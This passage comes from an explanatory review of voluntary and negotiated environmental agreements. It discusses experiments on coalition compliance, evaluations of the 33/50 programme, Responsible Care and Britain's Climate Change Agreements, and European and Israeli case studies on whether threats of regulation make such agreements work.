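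### Agreements that members can break

In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let half of their 160 students sign an agreement and then break it, which the Cornell players couldn't do. All the students played 13 rounds, without talking, in groups of 10 that changed every round. They earned $23 on average, with 10 laboratory dollars worth one real dollar.

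Each student chose whether to join an agreement to produce one unit of an unnamed product. A unit cost its producer seven laboratory dollars and gave everyone in the group three, including those who hadn't joined. If too few joined, there was no agreement and everyone received eight laboratory dollars. The students faced no threat of regulation, but they had the same temptation as firms to let others bear the cost.

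With these payoffs, three members were enough to make an agreement worthwhile, since each paid seven and got back nine. In another version, each member also paid 8.08 for enforcement, which raised the minimum to six members. Members in this version could break their promise, but they faced an 80% chance of being audited and fined six. A third version kept the higher cost and minimum but made members keep their promises, which let the researchers separate the effect of cheating from that of the higher cost. In the last version, members paid for enforcement and the agreement took effect only if all 10 students joined.

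| Version | Members needed | Agreement formed | Members who kept their promise | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, no cheating possible | 3 | 96% of rounds | 100% | 4.1 |
| High cost, no cheating possible | 6 | 62% | 100% | 3.8 |
| Members pay for enforcement | 6 | 54% | 68% | 2.5 |
| Members pay for enforcement, all must join | 10 | 88% | 71% | 6.3 |

When enforcement had to be paid for, average production fell from 4.1 units to 2.5. In theory, it should have risen from three units to six, because the agreement needed more members. McEvoy and colleagues attribute about 2.2 units of the 3.5-unit shortfall to the higher cost and membership minimum, which made agreements form less often, and the rest to cheating.

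When an agreement with paid enforcement and a minimum of six members formed, members who kept their promise earned 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have earned without an agreement. Outsiders earned 21.06.

Cheating was common even though it saved a member only four laboratory dollars and the expected fine was 4.80. But the difference was worth just eight real cents, and students had to work out the expected fine themselves. The result therefore shows that a weak deterrent can fail. A stronger one might have worked better.

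Requiring everyone to join didn't significantly change how many members kept their promise, but agreements formed more often and production rose to 6.3 units. Under this rule, no one could stay out and benefit from an agreement without contributing. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some students may have refused to join the smaller agreements because they didn't want outsiders to benefit at their expense. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) explore this kind of motive in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, using a model where some players dislike earnings gaps between members and outsiders.

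A rule requiring every firm to join would be harder to use in a real industry, because a single firm could block the agreement. The government would also have to be willing to reject an agreement that nearly every firm had signed.

Outsiders may sometimes help enforce an agreement. In experiments where players could pay to punish each other, McEvoy (2012) found that free-riding outsiders were as likely as members to punish members who broke their promises.

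### What students can show about firms

Experiments can show the effect of changing a single rule, such as whether players may talk, while the payoffs stay the same. Researchers can also directly observe how much players emit without any policy. Before facing a policy, the Cornell players emitted about 20 units each, as expected.

The ban on talking is probably the least realistic part of these experiments, since firms can negotiate through trade associations. But the players who could talk had an easy problem, because all six had the same costs and an equal split was an obvious answer. Firms with different costs would have to argue about who should cut how much.

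Firms also have far more at stake than students do. They can pay experts to work out the consequences of their choices, so they might make fewer of the mistakes that Suter and colleagues suspected. But they have reason to spend money fighting the law, which the students couldn't do.

Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, ran experiments with Chilean fishers as well as university students. As theory predicted, the fishers often formed groups to defend a shared resource, even when they couldn't keep outside poachers away. This suggests that people with practical experience of a shared problem will also form such groups, though fishers protecting their livelihood have different motives from companies trying to avoid a law.

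The Cornell players also knew that the tax would start in the next round if they missed the target. Real firms may doubt that a government will carry out its threat, and an experiment with an automatic tax can't show how that doubt would affect their behavior.

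## Statistical evaluations that compare participants with other firms

Unlike players in an experiment, whose rules are set by the researcher, real firms decide for themselves whether to join a voluntary agreement. Those that join often differ from the rest in ways that also affect how much they pollute, which is known as the selection problem.

Because companies choose whether to join, comparing members with other firms can mislead in either direction. A company that is about to close an old plant can join, do nothing more and count as a success, which makes the agreement look more effective than it is. But if an agreement mostly attracts heavy polluters that need a better reputation, its members will look worse than other firms even if it has led them to pollute less.

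### How researchers deal with selection

Evaluations often compare changes in pollution instead of levels. Suppose members cut their pollution from 100 units to 60, while outsiders go from 50 to 35. Members still pollute more, but they have cut 40% and outsiders only 30%. If members would otherwise have cut by the same percentage as outsiders, the agreement accounts for the extra 10 percentage points. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between firms, such as size, and of events that affect all of them, such as a recession. It fails if members' pollution was already changing at a different rate from outsiders'.

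Researchers can also match each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past pollution. But they can only match firms on recorded traits, which don't include a manager's private plan to replace a dirty machine. Some therefore use a selection correction, in which they estimate how likely each firm was to join, then use that estimate to adjust for unrecorded traits that might affect both joining and pollution. The correction relies on assumptions about those traits that nobody can fully check.

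An instrument is something that affects whether a firm joins but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution. For example, a scheme might admit some plants and exclude similar ones because of an old rule written for another purpose. Researchers can then compare eligible plants with ineligible ones without the plants' own choices distorting the comparison. This works only if pollution would have changed in the same way in both groups without the scheme.

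### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goals were to cut releases by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988 levels. Companies faced no penalty for missing them. The agency eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined.

Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases of these chemicals fell by 59% and those of other firms by 43%. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, investigated how much of this difference came from the programme. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. Their data on a slightly larger group of 325 firms show how much the two sides differed:

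| | Participants | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Average releases in 1990, weighted by toxicity | 0.90 million pounds | 0.12 million pounds |
| Average number of air pollution inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Share facing an enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Cut in releases, 1988–90 | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Average cut in releases, 1991–95 | 50% | 34% |

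Because the goals were measured from 1988, companies could count cuts they had made before the programme existed. In this sample, the firms that stayed out had made larger early cuts, in percentage terms, than the firms that joined. This does not fit critics' suspicion that firms had joined because they were already close to the goals.

After correcting for selection, Innes and Sam estimated that taking part reduced releases by more than 45% of participants' average 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of that reduction came in 1992, the first full year.

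This estimate may be too high, because the model measures releases in pounds and participants released nearly eight times as much as other firms. If every firm had cut its releases by a third without any programme, participants would still have cut more pounds than other firms, by an amount equal to about 29% of participants' releases. The model's adjustments for firm size and selection may remove some of this bias, but it's unclear how much.

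Other researchers have reached very different results. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews several of these studies. Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the programme with a reduction of about 28% over three years, although Innes and Sam put the same study's estimate at under 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that firms had made most of the cuts credited to the programme before it began. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that the results varied by industry. Among chemical companies, the benefit disappeared once she excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that an international treaty was already forcing firms to phase out.

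The programme may still have had some effect, especially in its first year. But estimates of that effect depend heavily on which firms, years and chemicals a researcher includes, so the official figures are a poor guide to its size.

### Inspectors and environmental groups

Innes and Sam also asked why firms joined, and found that a firm that had recently faced an enforcement action under air pollution law was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar firm that hadn't. The agency had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but they estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced the number of inspections at a facility by 37% and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%.

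Firms may therefore have joined partly to improve relations with their regulator. The evidence on inspections is less clear than these figures suggest, because the average number rose by almost the same amount at both groups' facilities. The estimated 37% reduction appears only after Innes and Sam adjust for other differences, such as firm size. When they instead model whether a facility had any inspection in a given year, they estimate a 26% reduction.

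Innes and Sam consider lighter enforcement a useful reward, since it can attract firms and save public money. But if a company would have made its promised cuts anyway, the public gets fewer inspections and nothing in return.

Like Maxwell and colleagues, they treated stronger environmental groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. They measured that strength by membership of the Sierra Club, a large American group, in the states where each firm had plants. Firms in states with more members per person were generally more likely to join the program, after adjusting for other differences. Where membership was 10% higher, releases were also about 3% lower, whether or not a firm had joined.

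This fits the idea that firms cut pollution to prevent new laws, but the result on releases is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Sierra Club members might also report violations to the authorities or complain directly to companies. Innes and Sam found that facilities in states with more members faced more enforcement actions, so some of the pressure may have come from enforcement of existing law.

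### Responsible Care in the United States

American chemical producers adopted Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. Their version contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Firms assessed their own progress, without the outside assessors that Canada later introduced. The trade association could expel a company but hadn't done so by the late 1990s.

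King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with the releases expected from a plant of the same size in the same narrow branch of industry. Participating companies tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than similar firms, so King and Lenox looked at how quickly firms improved.

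From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than outsiders relative to their branches of industry. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's lasting characteristics, this difference was no longer statistically significant. But they had little data for that test, because it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and total membership rose only from 130 to 160.

King and Lenox then compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. The gap remained when they controlled for lasting differences between firms. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the whole period, so someone who looked only at members could easily have credited Responsible Care with a trend that was stronger among non-members.

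One explanation is that membership gave poor performers cover, because the public couldn't tell which companies had changed their practices and which had only signed the principles. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on this study and later work to discuss two versions of this problem. In adverse selection, bad performers join to hide among better ones, which fits the membership data. In moral hazard, firms make less effort once they have joined because nobody checks them, which fits the slow improvement.

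King and Lenox consider other explanations. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve, so comparing the two groups would understate its benefits. The study covers only routine releases of toxic chemicals, and the programme might have done more to prevent accidents or protect workers. The results are no evidence that it reduced its members' pollution, and only weak evidence that it made matters worse.

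The evaluations also cover an early version of the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

### American climate programmes

After a proposed energy tax failed in 1993, American climate policy relied heavily on voluntary programmes, partly because the government had limited authority to regulate greenhouse gases. *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) found that more than a third of American voluntary environmental programmes dealt with global warming.

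Firms in Climate Challenge, a programme for electricity companies, set their own goals. This lets a company take account of its own costs, but also lets it choose a goal it already expects to meet. Studies that Coglianese and Nash review found no difference between participants' emission cuts and those of other firms. Another programme, Climate Wise, seems to have affected its members for at most a year or two.

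Some research on Climate Challenge suggests that companies that joined late were free riding on early joiners. Free riders in the models and experiments usually stay outside an agreement, but in Climate Challenge they could join and benefit from its reputation while leaving the work to others.

An average across all members can hide a difference between early and late members. Suppose 40 early members each cut emissions by 5% more than similar non-members, and 60 late members make no extra cuts. The average effect is 2%, which a study could easily fail to distinguish from zero. But a larger effect among early members wouldn't prove that the programme caused their cuts, since firms that already planned to reduce emissions had good reason to sign up quickly.

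Official reports could also make participants look better than they were. Under a federal scheme for registering greenhouse gas reductions, some companies reported cuts while their total emissions rose. A company could, for example, report an improvement at one power station and leave out an increase at another. Coglianese and Nash blame this on a lack of careful monitoring.

Even an effective programme achieves little if few firms join. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency's 11 programmes on greenhouse gases together had about 2,900 business members, out of millions of American businesses. In 2008 the agency's inspector general concluded that too few firms were joining to reduce emissions meaningfully.

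### Britain's Climate Change Agreements

Britain's energy levy of 2001 added about 15% to a typical company's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries received an 80% discount, which reduced the increase to about 3%, if they accepted a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. Trade associations negotiated a target for each sector, and the government then divided it among "target units", each consisting of one or more sites.

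The agreements covered 5,742 target units when the first results came in, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, *Energy Efficiency Targets*). A UK government assessment (2004) reported that 5,042 of them, or 88%, had kept their discount. Another 219 had lost it and 164 had left the agreements. The remaining 317 hadn't submitted data, according to the trade publication edie (*An agreeable situation*).

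The share keeping the discount rose to 98% in the next period and 99% in the one after. But a unit could keep the discount without meeting its own target if its sector met the sector target. In 2004 about 250 units benefited from this rule. Units that fell short could also buy emission allowances, which usually cost less per tonne of carbon than the full tax.

The targets themselves were probably easy. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, give several reasons to think so:

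- By 2002, the sectors reported yearly savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, although the target for 2010 was only 2.5 million. A collapse in steel production accounted for 2.6 million tonnes, but other sectors also did much better than required.
- More than two thirds of sectors chose a starting year before 2000, and some went back to 1990. They could therefore count savings from long before the agreements existed.
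- On average, the targets required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected an improvement of 4.8% without the agreements, but another forecast put it at 9.5%. A third, which included the effect of the levy, put it at 11.5%.

If the highest forecast was right, the average target required nothing extra from companies. The government also had reasons not to set stricter targets. It knew less than companies did about the cost of saving energy, and it worried about their ability to compete abroad.

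### What the full tax achieved

Martin and colleagues compared plants in the agreements with plants that paid the full tax. The plants that joined were typically larger and used more energy, so they had more to gain from the discount. A plant that expected its energy use to fall also had more reason to join, because its target would be easy to meet.

To deal with this, Martin and colleagues used the eligibility rules as an instrument. A plant could join only if it carried out certain activities covered by existing pollution law. Plants that made glass containers qualified, for example, but plants that recycled them didn't, though both activities use a lot of energy. The government set these rules only a year before the tax began, so firms had little time to change their processes to qualify. Eligible and ineligible plants had also followed similar trends beforehand.

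The researchers had production data on 6,886 plants and detailed fuel data on 1,079, up to 2004. They estimated that plants paying the full tax spent roughly 18% less on energy as a share of output, and used 22.6% less electricity, than they would have under an agreement. They found no significant effect on jobs, output or plant closures, although they could have missed small effects.

The evidence on carbon emissions is weaker. Plants that paid the full tax emitted an estimated 8.4% less, but the range of uncertainty includes no reduction. Martin and colleagues suggest that the true figure is between 8.4% and 22.6%. They get the upper figure by assuming that emissions fell as much as electricity use, which ignores any switch to gas or coal. The estimated difference in total energy use was close to zero and very uncertain.

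Plants in the agreements could therefore meet their targets and still use more electricity than they would have under the full tax. A plant that saved a million kilowatt-hours would avoid £4,300 of tax at the full rate but only £860 at the discounted rate. The target was supposed to make up for this weaker incentive, but a plant that had already met an easy target had little reason to save more.

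Martin and colleagues calculate that a tax without discounts would have reduced manufacturers' total electricity use by at least 13.4%. The discounts also cost the government an estimated £366 million in revenue in 2003.

The comparison is with a full tax rather than with no policy, so the agreements may still have achieved something. The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, judged the agreements more favourably. According to TABLE's *Climate change levy and climate change agreements*, it estimated that they would save 1.9 million tonnes of carbon by 2010, less than the 2.9 million the government had intended.

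Ekins and Etheridge (2006) concluded that the levy and agreements together had saved more carbon than a full tax would have. They argued that negotiating targets had made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. Their conclusion relies on official estimates of what would have happened anyway, which may have been too pessimistic. Martin and colleagues provide stronger evidence on electricity because they observed what plants did under each arrangement.

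However, a full tax might have been impossible to pass. Almost every European government that taxed energy or carbon gave discounts or exemptions to the industries that would have paid the most. The realistic alternative to the British agreements may have been a discount with no targets, and the agreements would look better compared with that.

### What these comparisons reveal about the threat

These studies mostly estimate the effect of joining a programme, not the effect of threatening a law. A threat can change the behaviour of every firm in an industry, including those that never join, in which case comparing members with outsiders misses much of its effect.

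Before launching the 33/50 programme, the Environmental Protection Agency had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals. Suppose each firm would have released 100 units with no threat and no programme. The planned rules lead non-participants to cut their releases to 80 units, while participants cut theirs to 75. Comparing the two groups would show a five-unit effect from the programme but leave out the 20 units that every firm cut because of the threat. A study could find that joining made no difference in an industry where the threat had greatly reduced releases.

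To measure the threat itself, researchers need to compare firms that face stronger and weaker threats. Innes and Sam come closest among these studies by using Sierra Club membership, but membership reflects local political pressure in general and doesn't show whether firms believed that the federal government would carry out its plans.

The effects of strong threats are also hard to study in American programmes. Brouhle and colleagues point out that US agencies depend on Congress for new laws, so they often can't make a credible threat on their own. The disappointing results of the climate programmes are therefore weak evidence about agreements that firms sign to escape a law they expect.

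In Britain, the tax was already in force and the penalty for missing a target was clear. Nearly all firms kept their discount, yet the agreements appear to have done less than the full tax. A credible penalty gives firms a reason to meet their targets, but it can't make up for targets that are too low.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes seem to work best when firms expect regulation. King came to a similar view after his work on Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often with third-party checks.

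The safety programme that American nuclear power companies ran through their own institute is often cited as a success. The institute twice shared its assessments with the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less with each other, so its better record may not be due to the regulator alone.

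## Case studies of negotiated agreements

A case study follows one agreement from the first negotiations to the results. It can show what the firms feared, who checked their figures and whether the government kept its side of the agreement. Statistical comparisons of members with outsiders mostly leave these things out. But a case study usually has no outsiders to compare with, so its estimate of what the firms would have done without the agreement is often a guess.

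In each of these four cases, an industry accepted a shared target while the government held a tax, a law or stricter permits in reserve:

| Case | Goal | Who measured progress | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian batteries | Collect and recycle a set share of used batteries | The industry's own collection organisation | A tax and a fine | Targets met or nearly met |
| Dutch covenants | Cut each industry's pollution in line with a national plan | Companies, with published results | Ordinary permits and civil courts | Considerable progress, but some failures |
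| German scrapped cars | Send less waste from old cars to landfill | The industry association | A comprehensive law | Success claimed without full figures |
| European car makers | Cut new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008 | Public authorities, using official test results | A possible European law | About 154 grams in 2008, and a law in 2009 |

### Used batteries in Belgium

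The Belgian battery industry negotiated with the government under the threat of a tax that already had a starting date. Kerret and Tal (2005) report in *Greenwash or Green Gain?* that a decree of July 1993 imposed an environmental tax on all batteries from the following January. The industry argued that the tax would mainly hurt consumers, and it commissioned a study that concluded a voluntary scheme would work better. The government signed an agreement in 1997.

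The industry created an organisation, Bebat, which put out collection boxes, ran an awareness campaign and did research to track its progress. Because the targets were national percentages, producers had a reason to recruit their competitors. Bryden and colleagues report that 90% of producers and distributors took part, covering at least 95% of the batteries sold in Belgium. The number of batteries collected rose every year.

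If the scheme missed its targets, the industry would have to pay for past years as well as future ones. Bryden and colleagues describe a fine on batteries that went unrecycled during the agreement, and Kerret and Tal describe a retroactive tax. Either would have removed much of the benefit of signing just to delay the law, which firms can do in Glachant's model.

The scheme probably had some additional effect, since people couldn't have used the collection boxes if nobody had put them out. It's harder to know how the scheme compares with the tax it replaced. Kerret and Tal consider the scheme more cost-effective, but the tax never applied to the batteries it covered, so nobody could observe the tax's effect on them.

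Germany had a battery agreement with similar aims to Belgium's, which Kerret and Tal describe as a failure. They say one major reason was the lack of any measure that would take effect if the industry fell short. The two agreements are about the closest the case studies come to a controlled comparison, but the threat of such a measure may not have been the only difference. Belgium also had a single organisation with the money and authority to collect batteries nationwide. And German producers weren't entirely safe from regulation, because the government issued a battery ordinance in 1998.

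### Dutch covenants

In the Netherlands, agreements were part of a national strategy. The first National Environmental Policy Plan, of 1989, set long-term targets for reducing pollution and divided them among industries. The government then negotiated an agreement, called a covenant, with each industry. Delmas and Terlaak explain in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* that both sides signed a covenant after parliament approved it, and that the authorities could enforce it in the civil courts like a private contract.

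Many covenants worked through the permits that factories needed anyway. Every four years, a chemical company wrote a plan for meeting its share of the industry's target. If the authorities approved the plan, it replaced the detailed instructions they normally put in the company's permit, and they couldn't change the conditions for four years. A company without an acceptable plan got an ordinary permit. Because the permit rules already existed, the government didn't need to pass a new law to make its threat of regulation credible.

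Environmental groups at first doubted that companies would change anything. Bryden and colleagues report that the groups acknowledged considerable progress once they could see the monitoring data, although some industries had trouble supplying theirs.

The covenant with the electricity industry shows how such an agreement can save money. The environment ministry had planned to tighten emission standards for power companies, which would have required them to spend heavily on pollution controls. Instead, the industry promised to reduce total emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. A joint body that already coordinated the four generating companies decided where to make the cuts, closing some older plants and fitting equipment to others. Kerret and Tal count this covenant among the successes.

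Under an informal Dutch agreement, the industry never met its targets for selling green electricity. A study cited by Bryden and colleagues attributed this to a lack of formal commitment, interest and enforcement. In a series of Dutch agreements on packaging, targets for an absolute reduction produced more improvement than targets that allowed packaging to grow with the economy.

A national habit of cooperation can't explain these differences, since they occur within one country. But they don't isolate the effect of a legal contract, because selling green electricity is a different problem from cleaning up a chemical plant.

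In the 1980s, Dutch authorities often preferred to talk with polluters rather than prosecute them, but in the early 1990s the courts began to convict more of them. Some of the progress under the covenants may therefore have come from stricter enforcement of existing law, and some would probably have happened anyway, as with the Dutch energy agreements.

### Scrapped cars in Germany

The German government had been preparing a comprehensive law on old cars when the economics ministry, worried about the cost to industry, pressed for a voluntary approach. Bryden and colleagues suggest that such a conflict within a government can lead companies to conclude that its threat to regulate isn't credible, which strengthens their bargaining position.

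The car makers agreed to be liable for recycling costs. In return they gained control over the sale of wrecks and over the networks of firms that dismantled them. A short ordinance supported the agreement by requiring dismantlers and shredders to obtain a certificate from an independent expert.

The independent verification worked badly because some of the experts were poorly qualified and the authorities didn't supervise them enough. As a result, many businesses held certificates without fully meeting the standards. Dismantlers had to invest about £155,000 on average to comply, and many businesses closed because they didn't apply for a certificate or failed to get one.

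The industry association said it was meeting the agreement's targets. Its monitoring report gave examples of achievements but no industry-wide figures, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

Töller (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy*, nevertheless calls the scrapped-car agreement successful. She appears to mean that industry did what it had promised, and she doesn't set out to measure the agreements' environmental effects. The agreement may well have led to better dismantling yards, but without industry-wide figures there is little basis for saying it reduced landfill by the promised amount. The government replaced the agreement with an ordinance in 2002 because European law required one.

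### Carbon dioxide from new European cars

In 1998 the association of European car makers promised the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The target was about 25% below the 1995 average. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009.

The goal was clear, and public authorities collected the official test results, so everyone could follow the industry's progress. The threat of legislation was weaker. The Commission had said it would consider a law if the industry fell short, but the law would need approval from the European Parliament and national governments, some of which had large car industries to protect. The commitment was also collective, with no targets for individual companies, so a manufacturer of heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones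 would bring the average down.

The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams, about 17% less than in 1995, so the industry had delivered roughly two thirds of the promised cut. Part of the reduction came from buyers switching to diesel cars, which some would have done without any agreement.

In 2009 the EU adopted Regulation 443/2009, which required new cars to average no more than 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The law gave each manufacturer its own target, imposed a fine for every gram above it, and took effect in stages from 2012 to 2015. The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the law applied in full.

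The law may not deserve all the credit for this, because fuel also became more expensive and several countries began to tax cars according to their emissions. Cars' emissions in the official laboratory tests also fell increasingly below their emissions on the road, so the pledge and the law both achieved smaller cuts than the official figures. Still, clear goals and public measurement weren't enough to make the industry keep its promise. A failed agreement can also take up a lot of time. In this case, eleven years passed between the promise and the law, and another three before the law began to apply.

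### Whether the government can keep its side

Delmas and Terlaak studied the government's side of negotiated agreements, its promise to hold back a new law or apply existing law more flexibly.

Delmas and Terlaak argue that negotiated agreements need an agency with enough freedom to make a deal, protect it from other parts of the state, and bring in a law if the industry breaks its word. If many other bodies can block the agency, its promise and its threat are not very credible. Many political scientists had argued, by contrast, that governments are most believable when courts, legislatures and regional authorities limit their power to change the rules.

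They support this by comparing four countries:

- The United States had no agreement that explicitly replaced a law for a whole industry. The president and Congress often belonged to different parties, which made it hard to threaten new legislation, and citizens could challenge a deal in court.
- Germany had about 90 agreements. The government normally had the support of parliament, industry associations could speak for their members, and citizens had few ways to challenge an agreement.
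- The Netherlands had more than 100. Its central government was strong, its courts couldn't overturn legislation, and it consulted environmental groups and even subsidised some of them.
- France had about 20. Most weren't legally binding, and the government often used them to try out standards that it later made law.

The American difficulties are clearest in Project XL, a 1990s programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency offered a factory more flexible rules if it promised to pollute less than the law allowed. Congress had never given the agency clear authority to relax the rules, so a company couldn't be sure its deal was legal. To avoid lawsuits, the agency brought local residents and campaigners into the negotiations. This could make the negotiations take so long that a company lost more than it gained.

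An industry can also be too divided to make a deal. In 1994 the agency began negotiating with American paint manufacturers over fumes from their products, but the companies were too different to agree on a target.

Delmas and Terlaak's comparison explains how easily a country can make agreements, but not how well those agreements work. Germany had nearly everything their theory calls for, but they describe its targets as not very stringent and note that campaigners were left out of the negotiations. Limits on a government's freedom can prevent weak agreements as well as good ones. The four countries also differ in so many ways that it's impossible to tell which institutions mattered most.

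Governments sometimes fail to do their part for simpler reasons. Bryden and colleagues describe a Swedish energy agreement that promised companies free audits, but the money ran out before every company had one. In Mexico, an agreement to reduce pollution depended on businesses moving to special industrial zones. The authorities took seven years to define the zones and still hadn't settled who would pay for the move. Companies can hardly be blamed for missing targets when the government hasn't provided what they need to meet them.

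### Why Germany stopped making agreements

Töller traced 13 German environmental problems through all their agreements and laws between 1977 and 2005. She also counted agreements across all German environmental policy and found several a year from 1984 to 2001, with a peak of 14 in 1986, but only four in total after 2001.

She tested two common explanations for why governments make such agreements. One is that laws are too rigid for complicated problems. She found only one of the 13 cases where a law seemed unworkable, a planned rule on reusing waste heat that had to cover every type of plant. The other explanation is that business is powerful enough to avoid regulation. Companies did often threaten job losses, but this worked much better when the economy was weak or the government already sympathised with business.

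European law mattered more, playing a part in ten of the 13 cases. A national ban on a product could count as an illegal barrier to trade. A government planning one had to notify the European Commission and then wait, for up to a year if the Commission intended to propose a European rule. A German voluntary agreement avoided both the legal risk and the wait because it had no legal force. In 1989 the environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, told parliament that this was one reason he had used voluntary agreements to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

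Manufacturers in Germany promised to stop using PCP, a toxic wood preservative, by April 1985, and they did. Banning it by law took much longer. The government issued a ban in 1987 but had to wait for the European Commission before putting it into force in 1989. France then took the matter to the European Court of Justice, and Germany didn't have legal certainty until 1994, ten years after the voluntary agreement.

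Negotiated agreements became harder to use in Germany as the EU adopted more environmental rules, because member states had to put European directives into national law and an informal agreement didn't count. Party politics also played a role. Angela Merkel, a conservative environment minister in the 1990s, accepted an average of 6.8 agreements a year, while her Green successor, Jürgen Trittin, accepted 1.7.

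Töller's findings complicate the view that industry keeps its commitments because the government threatens to legislate. If a government prefers an agreement because a law might be illegal or take years, its threat is weaker than it looks. Yet German industry generally kept its promises. In 1982 and 1984, for example, it agreed to reduce and then end the use of asbestos in construction, and it complied fully. It may have feared a ban, but it also faced alarming press reports about cancer deaths, and three nearby countries had already banned the material, so the threat of a German law can't fully explain its compliance.

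Keeping a promise didn't always solve the problem either. Aerosol makers met their targets for using fewer CFCs, but total CFC production in Germany didn't fall. The agreements covered only one use of the chemicals, and parliament eventually pressed for wider restrictions.

Failure did not reliably lead to a law either. An agreement on drinks packaging lasted long after it had clearly failed, because the government couldn't get a majority for regulation in the upper house of parliament. The agreement on scrapped cars ended even though it had succeeded. Companies watching these cases would have had little reason to think that their own performance determined whether the government would legislate.

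### Predicting a failure in Israel

Drawing on interviews with European experts and earlier research, Kerret and Tal proposed four factors for predicting whether an agreement will succeed: the power of the environmental authorities, including any threat of regulation; the terms of the agreement; how well organised and uniform the industry is; and how much the public cares.

They then applied this list to an agreement on air pollution that Israel's environment ministry and its manufacturers' association signed in 1998. The ministry wanted national limits on factory emissions but couldn't overcome other ministries' opposition. The agreement took many of its limits from German rules but left out the stricter ones for particular industries, and it gave factories 12 years to comply. Within a year, 96 factories and companies had signed. They made up only 7% of Israeli manufacturing but included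 most of the largest producers.

The agreement looked bad on Kerret and Tal's list because the ministry was weak, the terms gave companies no useful flexibility, and the public showed little interest. More than half of the signatory factories later said they were certain that Israel would never have passed binding limits, even without the agreement. This is rare direct evidence about whether firms believed a threat of regulation.

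Five years after the signing, researchers interviewed representatives of 105 participating factories and telephoned a matched group of factories that hadn't signed. About 45% of participants reported meaningful or extensive cuts in emissions. But 40% said the agreement had not affected their emissions, and only 11.5% called it the sole reason for an improvement. The factories that hadn't signed were just as likely to have invested in pollution controls.

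The ministry's own inspection results were more worrying. In 2002, up to 80% of the participating factories it inspected were breaking emission limits. This isn't a fair estimate for the whole group, because the ministry deliberately chose factories it found suspicious. However, the inspection reports for 2001 to 2003 listed 26 of the 85 participants in the survey data as violators, so at least 30% of them broke the rules.

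The ministry was also late in writing the new limits into each factory's business licence, which would have made the limits enforceable. Five years later, 30% of the factories still had licences without them.

The agreement did help the ministry learn. It gained its first inventory of industrial emissions, and its district offices began to ask for the same standards. Kerret and Tal therefore distinguish between agreements meant to go beyond existing law and those that help a weak authority prepare for a future law. They rate the Israeli agreement a failure as the first kind and a partial success as the second, although they think regulation could have brought nearly all the same benefits. The ministry at first described the agreement as a step towards binding limits, but later seemed content to leave things as they were.

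Kerret and Tal conclude that their predictors worked. Their evaluation is unusually good because it combines a comparison group with inspections. The prediction is less impressive, because they published it together with the results and tested it on only one agreement. Their list of predictors would be more convincing if it had also identified in advance agreements that later succeeded.

*New ways of governing environmental pollution from business* (Bracke, 2008) includes a wider comparison of 12 European agreements, with broadly similar findings. Bracke and Marc De Clercq examined whether results depended on a country's tradition of policymaking, the availability of another policy instrument, the structure of the industry and the competition within it. The structure of the industry and the availability of an alternative had the most influence. Bracke notes that governments can affect whether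 an alternative is available, but the structure of an industry is mostly beyond their control.

Making agreements stricter can have drawbacks, though. When the Belgian region of Flanders passed a law to make its agreements more binding, the agreements became more formal and the government used them more deliberately. But companies became less enthusiastic, especially in the early years, and the agreements lost some of the speed and flexibility that had made them attractive.

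### What the broad reviews found

After looking at a number of new case studies, the OECD in 2003 doubted that environmental agreements were effective and concluded that their economic efficiency was "generally low". That finding counts against the hope that companies will save money if they are free to choose their own methods.

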